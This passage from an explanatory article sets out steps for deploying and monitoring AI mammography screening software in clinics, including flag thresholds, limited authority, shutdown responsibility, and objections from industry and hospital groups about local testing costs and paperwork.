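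4. Set the threshold. The clinic uses its own recent results and takes account of how many flagged cases its staff can review. If it screens 500 women a week and has time for 30 extra reviews, it can flag at most 6%.
5. Start with limited authority. At first the software might only be able to request a second reader, and never clear a woman without a radiologist. The clinic can extend this authority once follow-up results support it.
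6. Monitor. Staff check inputs and flag rates every week. They also have radiologists re-read a random sample that includes unflagged cases, and they add cancers diagnosed later as those come in. The clinic decides beforehand what result will make it stop.
7. Name who can switch it off. Schabacker treats overriding one result, suspending the system across a unit and putting it back into use as separate decisions, each of which needs someone responsible. Staff also need a fallback that they have practised.

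A hospital with several committees can easily overlook the last step. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals make more than one group or person accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter name four. Sharing accountability may improve an evaluation, which can take weeks, but a nurse with an urgent problem at night still needs to know whom to call.

### Objections to these rules

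AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, objects that extra monitoring rules would duplicate existing ones and slow innovation. The AHA wants monitoring to focus on the riskiest products. That is sensible, since wrongly predicting a missed appointment does far less harm than missing a cancer. However, the AHA would also exempt many tools that advise clinicians, arguing that a clinician reviews each recommendation independently. The experiments on automation bias weaken that argument, because clinicians often followed wrong advice they were free to reject.

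Local testing is harder for small sites. Suppose a clinic screens 5,000 women a year, of whom 40 have cancer. After a year, its estimate of the software's sensitivity is still uncertain by about 11 percentage points. A test that costs \$40,000 adds \$8 to each of that year's screens, compared with 80 cents at a centre ten times the size. The AHA says that many rural hospitals and hospitals serving poor communities lack the staff for this work and have not adopted AI tools. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. A strict duty to test locally could widen this gap.

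Ten such clinics with the same machines could pool their results and reduce the uncertainty to less than 4 points. The pooled figure might hide one clinic with an unusual fault, but each clinic can still check its own flag rate in about ten weeks. That check takes little effort and would probably have caught the problems in both the London and the Swiss mammography studies. A supplier or regional centre could do the statistical work, but the clinic would have to report new equipment and changes in its patients.

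A third objection is that rules reward paperwork. A company can write an impressive monitoring plan and then ignore it, and a hospital can require a radiologist to look at every image without knowing whether the radiologist catches any errors. Lenz observes that the FDA's proposed benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers must already do.

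Written commitments are still useful if they contain numbers that someone can check. A plan could, for example, require staff to re-read 300 unflagged images every quarter and suspend the software after three missed cancers. A plan for "ongoing monitoring" is too vague for anyone to show that it wasn't followed. Regulators could ask for the results as well as the plan. The hospital survey could also include questions about the date, sample size and error rate of the latest test, and whether the hospital changed anything because of it.
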